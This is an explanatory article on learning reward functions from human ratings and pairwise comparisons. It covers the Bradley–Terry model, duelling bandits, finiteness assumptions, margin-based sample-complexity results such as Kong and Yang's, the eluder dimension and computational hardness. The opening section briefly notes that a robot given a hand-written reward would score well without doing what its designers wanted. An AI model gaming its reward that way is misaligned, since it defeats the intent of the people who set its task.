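# Reward learning from preference feedback over continuous or large outcome spaces

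## How rewards are inferred from judgements, and what is assumed to be finite

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses human judgements to estimate a reward function, which gives each possible result a number, higher for better. A computer can then search for results that score well. The approach suits tasks where people recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. With a simple hand-written reward, the robot would often score well without doing what its designers wanted. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn rewards from people's preferences and then train the models to earn them.

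Many of the methods, and most of the proofs about them, assume that something in the problem is finite, such as the number of possible outcomes. This assumption is often false in practice. A motor setting can take any value in a range, and nobody could list all the essays that a language model might write.

### Outcomes, a judge and a learner

An outcome is the thing a person judges, such as a single action, a parameter setting, a written response, or a trajectory, which is a record of what a robot or game-playing program observed and did over time. Each outcome y has a true reward r(y) that nobody observes directly. A judge's answers depend on this reward but contain errors. The learner is the algorithm that chooses which outcomes to show the judge and fits an estimate of r to the answers. The estimate is usually called a reward model, and in recent work it is nearly always a neural network.

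In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, software agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could pick the better clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the current reward estimate and its behaviour provided new clips. The program refitted the estimate to all the answers so far. It also kept several reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and showed contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most. This crude selection rule made the results worse in some tasks.

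### Ratings and comparisons

Under scalar feedback, also called bandit feedback, the judge sees one outcome and the learner receives a noisy version of that outcome's reward. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) describes the standard set-up, in which the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and observes a noisy number based on that arm's value, but learns nothing about the other arms.

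In a pairwise comparison, or duel, the judge sees two outcomes and picks the better one. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret*, write p_ij for the probability that the judge prefers arm i to arm j. Given the pair, each answer is random and independent of earlier answers.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual argument for comparisons, that people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign well-calibrated scores. Comparisons also need no shared scale, so it does not matter if one judge's "seven out of ten" is another's "nine" (Wirth, 2017, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*). However, they provide less information than scores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) notes that a binary comparison carries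 a single bit and leaves open how much better the winner is. If both outcomes are poor, the judge can at best call them equal. The same paper cites a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less mentally demanding than comparing. Whether comparisons are easier probably depends on the task, and Christiano and colleagues claimed they were for only some of theirs.

### The Bradley–Terry model

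To get from comparisons to numbers, the learner needs a rule that connects the two. The most common rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The log-odds of preferring y to y' equal the reward of y minus the reward of y'.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The judge then prefers A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B, 2.72 to 1 for B over C, and 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.4 to 1 for A over C. The assumption requires odds to multiply in this way. If a real judge preferred A to C 99 times in 100 while the other two probabilities stayed at 0.73, no three rewards would fit.

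The learner works in the opposite direction, from answers to rewards, by maximum likelihood: it looks for the reward function under which the observed answers are most probable. For n comparisons in which y_i⁺ beat y_i⁻, this means minimising the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(y_i⁺) − r(y_i⁻)), summed over i = 1, …, n.

With the example's rewards, the loss increases by 0.13 when A beats C and by 2.13 when C unexpectedly beats A. If the only data are 100 duels between A and B, and A wins 73 of them, the loss is smallest when the gap between their rewards is ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true gap of 1.

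Adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. Rewards of 12, 11 and 10, for example, give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether the outcomes are good in any absolute sense, however many are collected. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training on them. Doubling the rewards to 4, 2 and 0, by contrast, would raise the probability of preferring A to B from 0.73 to 0.88. Under this model, the size of a reward gap therefore measures how reliably the judge tells two outcomes apart.

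The choice of pairs also affects which rewards can be inferred. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, the learner can shift the rewards of one pair together without changing those of the other, so the data do not determine how A ranks against C. Pukdee and colleagues identify this property, which they call connectivity, as one of two factors that govern how many comparisons a learner needs. They also show that when real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the fit approaches, with enough data, the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the judge's real ones. Closeness is averaged over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data, so two learners who show the same judge different pairs may end up with different rewards.

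Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of an error approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but human judges sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%.

### From psychology to reinforcement learning

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a mathematical model of pairwise comparison in 1927 to measure attitudes and sensations that have no natural unit. Two years later, the logician Ernst Zermelo published a method for ranking chess players from their games. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952. The Elo ratings that chess players use today rest on the same idea, and a difference in points corresponds to a probability of winning.

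The work described so far used data that had already been collected. In duelling bandits, a learner picks the next pair to compare. The problem grew out of the evaluation of search engines, where, as *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* recounts, work by Radlinski and colleagues suggested that relative feedback gives more accurate estimates of which ranking is better. Yue and colleagues studied the version with K arms in 2012. Later researchers dropped the hidden reward and kept only the table of probabilities p_ij. Such a table may have no Condorcet winner, an arm that beats each of the others more than half the time. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) instead uses the arm that beats the most others. This problem does not arise under Bradley–Terry, because an arm with the highest reward beats every arm with a lower one.

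Meanwhile, roboticists were learning rewards from preferences over trajectories. Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) handled continuous problems with four degrees of freedom by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with neural networks and moved to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They also asked for judgements of short clips instead of whole trajectories. They needed about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a simulated backflip was learned from 900 bits of feedback. The deep-learning work produced impressive experimental results on outcome spaces that cannot be listed, but it had no proofs comparable to those for duelling bandits, which covered a list of K arms.

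### Four things that may be finite

"Finite" can describe the outcomes, the labels a judge may give, the values of the true reward, or the candidate reward functions the learner searches. A proof may require only one of these to be finite, so it helps to distinguish them.

A reward inferred from yes/no labels can take more than two values. If the outcomes are the positions of a dial between 0 and 1, and the judge approves position y with probability y, then the approval rate takes every value from 0 to 1. A learner could estimate the rate at any one position to any desired accuracy by asking about that position enough times.

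Kharyal and colleagues treat each rating, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", as a range of total reward, so two trajectories rated "good" may still differ in reward. The earlier method of White and colleagues pushed the estimated reward of every trajectory towards the middle of its rating's range, almost as if each rating were a single value. Kharyal and colleagues proved that this can exclude the judge's true reward function even when the ratings contain no errors.

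A reward can also have finitely many values when the set of outcomes is infinite. For example, a written proof is either valid or invalid, so its reward may have just two values, but there are infinitely many possible proofs. A referee could report their confidence that a proof is valid as any percentage from 0 to 100, which would make the labels continuous even though the reward has only two values.

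The set of candidate reward functions can be finite even when the outcomes and the reward values both form a continuum. Suppose the learner already knows that the reward of dial position y is either y or 1 − y. One error-free comparison of 0.2 with 0.8 then shows which candidate is right. A problem with only two outcomes, however, has infinitely many candidates unless the learner knows something more, because any pair of numbers is a possible reward function.

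| Case | Outcomes | Labels | Reward values | Candidate reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three drinks, each rated on a continuous slider | Finite | Infinite | At most three | Infinite |
| Written proofs marked valid or invalid | Infinite | Finite | Two | Infinite |
| Dial positions compared in pairs, reward unknown | Infinite | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Dial positions compared in pairs, reward either y or 1 − y | Infinite | Finite | Infinite | Two |

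The only dependency, shown in the top row, is that N outcomes can have at most N different rewards. This limit still leaves infinitely many candidate reward functions, because the reward values are not given in advance. If the k possible values are given, the number of candidates falls to k^N. For 100 outcomes with rewards of 0 or 1, there are still 2^100 candidates, or about 10^30. Large finite sets can therefore be as unmanageable as infinite ones, and a language model's possible responses up to some fixed length are an example.

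### What a finite set guarantees before any data

If the list of outcomes is finite, then however the judge ranks them, a reward function can describe the ranking and a best outcome exists.

A ranking here must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the judge prefers one or regards them as tied. It must also be transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that every such ranking of a finite set has a reward function (economists say "utility function") that represents it. They give the worst outcome, and any tied with it, the number 1, remove these from the list, give the worst of the remaining outcomes the number 2, and so on until none are left. Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who prefers seats farther back and, within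 a row, seats farther left. The rightmost seat in the front row gets 1 and the leftmost seat in the back row gets 2,000.

The guarantee extends to countable sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end. If the nth outcome has weight 2^(−n), the reward of each outcome can be defined as the total weight of everything strictly worse than it. When A is better than B, everything worse than B is also worse than A, and so is B itself, so A has the larger reward.

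The guarantee fails on a continuum. Suppose the outcomes are all the points (a, b) of the plane instead of the cinema seats, with the same kind of preference, for larger a first and for larger b only to break ties. This is called the lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words in the same way. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no reward function represents it. If one did, then for every value of a, the reward of (a, 1) would exceed the reward of (a, 0), leaving an interval between the two numbers. The intervals for different values of a could not overlap, because any point with a larger a is preferred to any point with a smaller one. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction. This is impossible, because the fractions are countable and the values of a are not.

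Debreu also showed that the guarantee holds on the plane if preferences are continuous, meaning that if one outcome is preferred to another, sufficiently small changes to either leave that preference unchanged. The lexicographic order is not continuous, because it ranks (5, 1) above (5, 0), but lowering the first coordinate of (5, 1) by any amount reverses the ranking.

A finite set of outcomes also always has a best one, whatever the rewards, but an infinite set may not, even if it is countable. If the outcomes are the whole numbers and the reward of n is n, there is always a better outcome. Similarly, if the outcomes are dial positions y strictly between 0 and 1 and the reward of y is y, none is best. Adding the end point 1 does not help if the reward drops to 0 there. The standard remedy on a continuum is to require a continuous reward on a compact set, which for outcomes like dial settings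 means a bounded set that includes its edges.

People's answers are not always transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 respondents, only 15% were fully consistent, and the median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Two of the packages described the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order, and a quarter of respondents gave inconsistent answers when they compared these two and a third package. The Bradley–Terry model can treat occasional mistakes as noise, but an effect of wording is systematic.

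Having finitely many outcomes also helps less when outcomes depend on chance. A policy, meaning a rule for how to act, generally leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and even two outcomes allow infinitely many distributions. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) uses a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to state when expected reward can express a ranking of distributions. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must not change when both sides are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportion. Also, if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. A judge who ranks any policy with a chance of catastrophe, however small, below every policy without one breaks the last two conditions. Under expected reward, any finite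 penalty for the catastrophe would become tolerable at a low enough probability. The paper shows that a best policy can still exist for such a judge, but it assumes finite sets of observations and actions and leaves infinite ones to later work.

### Regret, sample complexity and computing time

Regret measures how much reward the learner loses while it is still learning. If y* is the best outcome and the learner chooses y_t in round t, its regret after T rounds is the sum of r(y*) − r(y_t) over those rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward of the learner's choices approaches the reward of the best outcome.

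The definition of regret needs a small adjustment for duels because each round involves two outcomes. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) follows Yue and colleagues in averaging the best arm's advantage over both, where the advantage is the probability of winning minus one half. With the earlier rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a duel between B and C has a regret of (0.23 + 0.38)/2 = 0.31, and a duel of A with itself has a regret of 0. Chen and Frazier use two simpler measures. Strong regret is 1 for any round in which the learner does not play the best arm on both sides, while weak regret is 1 only if the learner does not play the best arm at all. Weak regret suits a shop that shows a customer two products and needs only one of them to be right.

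Guarantees of this kind usually get worse as the number of arms grows. According to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey of the field, Chen and Frazier's algorithm has a total expected weak regret that stays constant however long it runs. For K arms, that constant is proportional to K log K when the arms have a full order and to K² when there is only a Condorcet winner. With infinitely many arms, such a bound gives no guarantee. The learner then has to generalize from the outcomes it has shown to those it hasn't, which requires an assumption about how their rewards are related.

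Sample complexity is the number of judgements a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with high probability. In the simplest case, the learner decides which of two outcomes is better by taking the majority of n repeated duels. If the judge picks the better outcome with probability ½ + γ, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of a wrong majority is at most e^(−2nγ²). For A and B in the example, γ is 0.23, and 29 duels are enough to bring that chance below 5%. For two outcomes whose rewards differ by only 0.1, γ is about 0.025, and roughly 2,400 duels are enough. γ is a margin, meaning how far the judge's accuracy is above chance. Margin and connectivity are the two factors in the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues.

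A finite set without ties has a smallest gap between rewards, so some fixed number of duels is enough to find the best outcome with high probability. When a continuous reward varies over a continuous range, some outcomes have rewards arbitrarily close to the best, and no fixed number of duels can distinguish all of them from the best. Proofs for continuous spaces generally guarantee only an outcome within some tolerance ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ.

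A method can need few judgements and still require an impractical amount of computation. For example, with the 2^100 candidates from earlier and a judge who never errs, the learner could predict each answer by a majority vote of the candidates that agree with all the answers so far. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of those candidates, so the learner can be wrong at most 100 times. But taking the vote directly would require evaluating about 10^30 functions.

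In practice people's time is the scarcer resource, and designers use computation to save it. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn to play an Atari game well. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

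## Yes/no grading: recovering a reward with only a few possible values

Learning a continuous reward to within a smaller tolerance ε usually takes more judgements. Kong and Yang (2023) proved in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* that this need not be so when the true reward has only two values. Once the learner's estimate is accurate enough to tell good outcomes from bad ones, rounding it to 0 or 1 removes the remaining error. The number of judgements then depends on the judge's reliability and the complexity of the judge's behaviour, but not on ε.

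### A noisy judge with a margin

In Kong and Yang's set-up, an agent such as a robot acts in episodes of H steps. At each step it is in some state s and takes an action a, and the judge grades the pair z = (s, a). Every pair has a true reward r(z) of 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The judge answers "good" with probability f*(z), and a threshold connects this probability to the reward:

r(z) = 1 if f*(z) > 1/2, and r(z) = 0 otherwise.

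The more frequent answer is always right, though any single answer may be wrong. In the earlier dial example, the approval rate was the reward, whereas here approval rates of 60% and 90% both mean a reward of 1.

Grading an outcome with an approval rate very close to 1/2 takes as many judgments as deciding a duel between near-equals. Kong and Yang rule out such cases by assuming a margin Δ > 0, with |f*(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every outcome z. Statisticians call this condition bounded noise or Massart noise. If the judge is right at least 80% of the time on every outcome, the margin is 0.3.

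The learner also starts with a class F of candidate functions, which must include f*. In Kong and Yang's examples, each outcome has d known numerical features, the approval rate depends on a weighted sum of them, and only the weights are unknown.

### Measuring an infinite class of candidates

Such a class is infinite, so we measure its size by a covering number instead of a count. The covering number at scale α is the smallest number of functions such that every candidate lies within α of one of them at every outcome. For example, if the outcomes are dial positions from 0 to 1 and the candidates are straight lines that stay between 0 and 1, each line is determined by its values at the two ends. At α = 0.05, ten values for each end are enough, so 100 lines cover the class. With d weights instead of two, the covering number grows roughly as (1/α)^d, and its logarithm as d log(1/α).

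The eluder dimension measures how many outcomes can each still be surprising after the earlier ones have been judged. An outcome z is α-dependent on earlier outcomes z_1, …, z_m if any two candidates f and f' that satisfy

√(Σ (f(z_i) − f'(z_i))²) ≤ α

also differ by at most α at z. If z is not α-dependent, it is α-independent: two candidates can nearly agree on everything so far and still disagree about z. The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which every outcome is independent of the ones before it, at some common scale of α or more.

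If K outcomes have unrelated approval rates, each can be a surprise, and the eluder dimension is K. If the approval rate is a straight-line function of a dial setting, there is little room for surprise once the learner knows the rate at both ends. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the eluder dimension for linear functions of d features, and both grow as d log(1/α). Kong and Yang divide both measures by log(1/α) and write dim(F) for the larger result. For linear functions of d features, dim(F) is at most proportional to d, even if the outcomes form a continuum.

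### The algorithm

The agent first explores without any reward. It gives itself a bonus for reaching states and actions it has rarely tried, and it records the pairs it visits in a pool. Nobody needs to judge anything during this phase. The learner then works through the pool as follows:

1. For each outcome z in the pool, compute b(z), the largest disagreement |f(z) − f'(z)| between two candidates that nearly agree on the outcomes selected so far.
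2. Select the outcome with the largest b(z), and repeat until there are N selections.
3. Ask the judge to label all N selections "good" (1) or "bad" (0).
4. Find the candidate with the smallest sum of squared differences from these labels.
5. Replace it with a nearby function from a finite cover of the class, and give each outcome a reward of 1 if this function exceeds 1/2 there and 0 otherwise.

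The values b(z) depend on which outcomes the learner has selected but not on their labels, so the judge can label all the selected outcomes in one batch. Christiano and colleagues also asked about outcomes on which their models disagreed, but they measured disagreement among a handful of trained networks, while here it is measured over every candidate that remains plausible. The finite cover in the last step only makes the proof easier, and Kong and Yang believe a finer analysis could do without it.

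In the dial example, suppose the true approval rate is f*(y) = 0.2 + 0.6y, the candidates are straight lines, and the pool includes both ends but no positions between 1/3 and 2/3, so the margin is 0.1. Two straight lines always differ most at one end, so the learner asks only about positions 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 220 answers at each end put both estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. The line through the two estimates is then within 0.1 of f* everywhere, which puts every position in the pool on the correct side of 1/2. The total is 440 answers, regardless of how many positions the pool contains.

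### Why the number of judgements does not depend on ε

Kong and Yang's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm recovers the reward of every outcome in the pool. The number of judgements is at most a constant times

(dim² + dim · log(1/δ)) · log²(dim) / Δ²,

or roughly dim²/Δ².

The proof has three steps. First, Hoeffding's inequality and the covering number show that the fitted function is close to f* in aggregate over the selected outcomes. Second, the eluder dimension limits how often a selected outcome can have a large disagreement b(z). Ignoring logarithms, the N values of b(z) sum to at most about dim · √N, so their average is at most about dim/√N. Because b(z) never increases as the selection grows, the largest disagreement remaining in the pool is no greater than this average. Taking N of order dim²/Δ² reduces it to Δ/2. The fitted function and f* are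 both plausible candidates, so they differ by at most Δ/2 throughout the pool. Third, moving to the finite cover adds at most another Δ/2. The total error is therefore at most Δ, and since f* is more than Δ away from 1/2, the estimate is on the same side of 1/2 as f*.

More labels could bring the estimated approval rates closer to f*, but they would not change any reward in the pool. To find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best, the agent still needs a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε². The judge, however, answers only about H · dim²/Δ² questions. The factor H appears because each step of an episode has its own reward function. Kong and Yang compare this with standard reinforcement learning, where the number of reward queries grows at least as fast as 1/ε². When ε is large and the margin Δ is small, though, standard reinforcement learning can need fewer queries.

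The result about policies applies to fewer problems than Theorem 1. Kong and Yang prove it for finite state and action spaces, and for larger state spaces whose transitions follow a linear model with non-negative features. In the second case, the number of episodes required grows with the square of the number of actions, so the guarantee does not extend to a continuous motor setting.

The algorithm needs Δ as an input, but the learner can find a suitable value by trial. It starts with a guess of 1/2, runs the procedure and checks whether every estimate in the pool differs from 1/2 by more than half the guess. If not, it halves the guess and starts again. This increases the total work by only a logarithmic factor.

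### A small simulated test

Kong and Yang tested the method with a simulated judge on random problems with two steps per episode, 20 states and five features. They compared active selection with drawing questions uniformly from the same pool and averaged the results over 100 trials. "Shortfall" below is the best policy's expected total reward minus the learned policy's.

| Margin Δ | Choice of questions | Judgements | Shortfall |
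|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Uniform | About 200 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | Active | About 70 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | Active | About 150 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | Active | 100 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | Active | 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | Active | 100 | 0.005 |

Active selection needed about a third as many judgements, and a larger margin made the problem much easier. The 150 judgements compare with about 2,000 steps of exploration and are far below the d²/Δ² bound, which is 10,000 before any constants for five features and Δ = 0.05.

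The test favours the theory because the simulated judge followed a linear model that the learner knew, and because Kong and Yang created each margin by removing the states that violated it. At most 70 different pairs could occur, since the starting state was fixed and there were ten actions at the first step and three at the second. The experiment therefore supports active selection on a small finite problem, but does not show how the method performs with human judges or continuous outcomes.

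### From two levels to a continuous scale

Kong and Yang extend the method to rewards that take the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. The judge picks one of these levels, for example "bad", "average" or "good" when n = 2. The judge's average answer is f*(z), and the true reward is the level nearest to it. The margin is now the distance between f*(z) and the closest boundary between two levels. The bound on the number of judgements is still about dim²/Δ².

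Although n does not appear in this formula, it limits how large Δ can be. Kong and Yang do not carry out the following calculation, which uses the theorem. Neighbouring boundaries are 1/n apart, so every value between them is within 1/(2n) of the nearest one. The same limit applies to the lowest and highest levels, because each covers an interval of width 1/(2n) with a boundary on only one side. Therefore Δ < 1/(2n) and 1/Δ² > 4n², so the bound grows at least as fast as n² when everything else is fixed.

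| Steps n | Levels | Upper limit on Δ | Lower limit on 1/Δ² | Relative to the best binary case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.05 | 400 | 100 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.005 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

This growth applies to judges whose errors can span the whole scale. If a judge's answers always fall on one of the two levels on either side of f*(z), their variance is at most 1/(4n²), which shrinks as fast as the square of the largest possible margin. The number of answers needed to grade a single outcome could then stay roughly constant as n grows. A finer scale requires more answers when people use it no more precisely than a coarse one.

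For a continuous reward, the usual dependence on ε returns. Suppose the reward is f*(z) itself. Rounding it to the nearest level causes an error of up to 1/(2n), so keeping the error within ε requires n ≥ 1/(2ε), which makes 4n² at least 1/ε². The learner therefore gains nothing by rounding. The first two steps of the proof don't use the levels, and with ε in place of Δ they show that about dim²/ε² labels are enough to estimate every approval rate in the pool to within ε.

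### Outcomes near the boundary

Kong and Yang defend the margin assumption by arguing that nobody should expect help from a judge whose answers are nearly random. This is reasonable for a judge who is poor at the whole task, but even an expert will find some outcomes ambiguous. On a continuum, such outcomes are usually unavoidable. If the approval rate varies continuously along a dial, from below 1/2 at one end to above it at the other, it must equal 1/2 somewhere in between, so no positive margin exists. A uniform margin therefore requires either a jump in the approval rate or a gap in the set of outcomes, such as the missing middle third of the earlier dial.

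A finite pool avoids an exact tie but still requires a great many answers. With 1,000 evenly spaced positions on the full dial, at 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on, the positions nearest the middle have approval rates only 0.0003 from 1/2, so the calculation that gave 440 answers now gives about 49 million.

Kong and Yang also analyse a weaker condition, called low noise or Tsybakov noise. Under any policy, the probability of reaching an outcome whose approval rate is within t of 1/2 must be less than c · t^α, for some constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1. The learner then lets Δ shrink as the pool grows and accepts a few wrong labels. The bound on judgements grows as 1/ε^(4/α), or 1/ε⁴ at best, so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 16, compared with 4 for the standard rate. Even this weaker condition fails if the agent can set the dial itself, because a policy could choose the ambiguous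 position every time.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) instead gives a bound that counts the ambiguous outcomes. The learner sees outcomes one at a time, predicts each label, and asks the judge only when it is unsure. For any threshold t, the number of questions is at most roughly the number of outcomes with a margin below t, plus a term proportional to the eluder dimension divided by t². A few ambiguous outcomes therefore add a few questions to the bound without changing the second term.

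The same paper shows that the factor 1/Δ² is unavoidable in the worst case. Any learner that makes few mistakes on every problem with margin Δ must, on some problem, ask a number of questions proportional to the star number divided by Δ². The star number resembles the eluder dimension, but each outcome must remain surprising after the learner knows all the others, not only the earlier ones. It is never larger than the eluder dimension and is often similar in size. The lower bound is linear in the star number, so Kong and Yang's dim² may be improvable.

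Similar bounds hold for pairwise comparisons. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs at most about d²/Δ² comparisons, where d is the eluder dimension and Δ measures how clearly the best action beats every other one. The algorithm works without knowing Δ, but its regret bound grows with the number of actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes that dependence for rewards that are linear in known features. It also tests a practical version on a language model, using the model's own predicted preference instead of a human label whenever the prediction is confident. This version matched a standard training method with about half the human labels. Both proofs assume a minimum positive gap between the best action and the rest,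 which a continuous reward on a continuous range does not have.

### Choosing the class of candidates

If f* is not in the class, active selection can hide the problem. Suppose the judge approves the middle third of a dial 80% of the time and the rest 20% of the time. The margin is large, at 0.3, but a learner that fits only straight lines will query only the two ends, where lines differ most. Because approval is near 20% at both ends, it classifies every position as bad, and more labels only increase its confidence. Uniform queries would at least include the middle, where the answers don't fit any line that also fits the ends.

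A richer class makes such mistakes less likely but can have a very large eluder dimension. Li and colleagues studied a single ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that computes a weighted sum plus a constant and replaces negative results with 0. With d inputs and weights of size up to R, its eluder dimension at scale α is at least (R/(4α))^(d/2). For ten inputs, R = 1 and α = 0.01, that is about 9.8 million, although the unit has only 11 adjustable numbers. The dimension is so large because a ReLU can be zero almost everywhere and positive only in a small region, and millions of such regions fit side by side. Finding that the ReLU is zero in one region gives the learner no information about the others. Because this bound grows much faster than log(1/α), Kong and Yang's dim(F) is infinite for the class, and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee.

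Li and colleagues also found the opposite case. For example, with 100 switches, the reward could depend on whether an even number of those in some hidden subset are on. There are 2^100 settings and as many candidate rewards, but the eluder dimension is at most 100. A model that passes a weighted sum of features through an increasing function would need about 2^50 features to represent all the candidates. The eluder dimension can therefore reflect structure that the number of outcomes, candidates or features does not.

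The function σ from the Bradley–Terry model causes a further difficulty because it is nearly flat at its extremes. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, measure this flatness with a constant κ, the reciprocal of σ's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. For rewards from −5 to 5, κ is more than 22,000. They cite a proof that the standard eluder dimension must grow with κ for such models, and they define a version adapted to σ that avoids this. The main term of their regret bound doesn't depend on κ, but a term that matters less as the number of rounds grows still does.

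### Few queries can still mean infeasible computation

A small eluder dimension is sufficient but not necessary for learning from few judgements. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) studies how many queries a learner needs to find a nearly best outcome, given scalar feedback and a known class of reward functions. It proves that no "combinatorial dimension" can determine this number for every class. A combinatorial dimension, such as the eluder dimension, is any measure whose value can be shown to be at least d using finitely many outcomes and functions.

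The proof takes a class with a high dimension and adds one outcome whose reward encodes which of the other outcomes is best. The dimension remains high, but without noise the learner now needs only two queries, one to read the encoded answer and one to check that outcome. This requires at least as many possible reward values as outcomes, which the theorem assumes. The method would fail if rewards could only be 0 or 1 and some outcome always had reward 1. Every query would then return 0 until the learner found a best outcome, so no outcome's reward could encode which other outcome is best. Adding a third possible reward value would be enough to fix this. For example, ten extra outcomes with rewards of 0 or 1/2 could encode in binary which of 1,000 outcomes is best.

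Clues of this kind can fail when there is noise. In another of Brukhim and colleagues' examples, the outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under the i-th candidate function, outcome i has reward 1, outcome 0 has reward 1/(2i), and all others have reward 0. Without noise, one query of outcome 0 reveals i. With Gaussian noise of any fixed size, no finite number of queries is enough for every i, because the values 1/(2i) are too close together when i is large. Each of these functions takes only three values, so limiting rewards to finitely many values does not guarantee that learning is possible. Kong and Yang's levels are finite in number, known in advance and separated by a margin.

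Noise does less damage when the outcomes and candidates are finite and the noise is small compared with the gaps between possible rewards. Brukhim and colleagues show that the learner can then round each noisy reward to the nearest possible value and proceed as if there were no noise. This takes no more queries than the noiseless case, with a slightly higher chance of failure. With larger noise, the clue still helps but the learner needs more queries. In an example with K ordinary outcomes and one clue, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the number of queries needed from one to about K^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The learner queries the clue until about K^(2/3) possibilities remain and then tests those individually.

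Informative outcomes may also have low reward. Brukhim and colleagues construct problems that need about d noisy queries, in which any algorithm that reliably finds the best outcome must incur regret proportional to d. Another algorithm keeps its regret to about √T after T rounds, but when T is of order d, it cannot also reliably find the best outcome.

Their main result on computing time uses a class with 2^(n+1) + 1 outcomes. The reward of the first outcome encodes a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. Each of the next 2^n outcomes is one setting of the variables, and the reward of the first setting that makes the formula true encodes a number c. Among the last 2^n outcomes, number c has the highest reward, 1. If no setting makes the formula true, the first outcome is best. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only two queries to identify the best outcome. It queries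 the first outcome to read the formula, computes the first setting that makes it true, and queries that setting to read c.

Finding that setting is the Boolean satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Brukhim and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find the best outcome for every such class in time polynomial in n unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists believe that RP = NP is false, because it would mean that every problem in NP, including satisfiability, has a fast randomised algorithm. The difficulty lies in choosing what to query, since fast algorithms exist for the usual component tasks in this class: finding a function that fits the observations, predicting rewards with little total error, and finding the best outcome of a given function. Brukhim and colleagues also extend the result to noise of constant size, where about n² queries are enough but the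 computation remains infeasible unless RP = NP.

Kong and Yang's theorems are likewise about the number of judgements and episodes, not computing time. Computing the disagreement b(z) is routine linear algebra for linear candidates, but for a general class the learner must search over pairs of functions for every outcome in the pool and repeat the search after each selection.

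## Graded comparisons: "slightly better" and "much better"

Kong and Yang assumed that the reward itself has a few levels. Many datasets for training language models instead use graded labels for a continuous reward. An annotator picks the better of two responses and grades how much better it is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in which annotators called the winner "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

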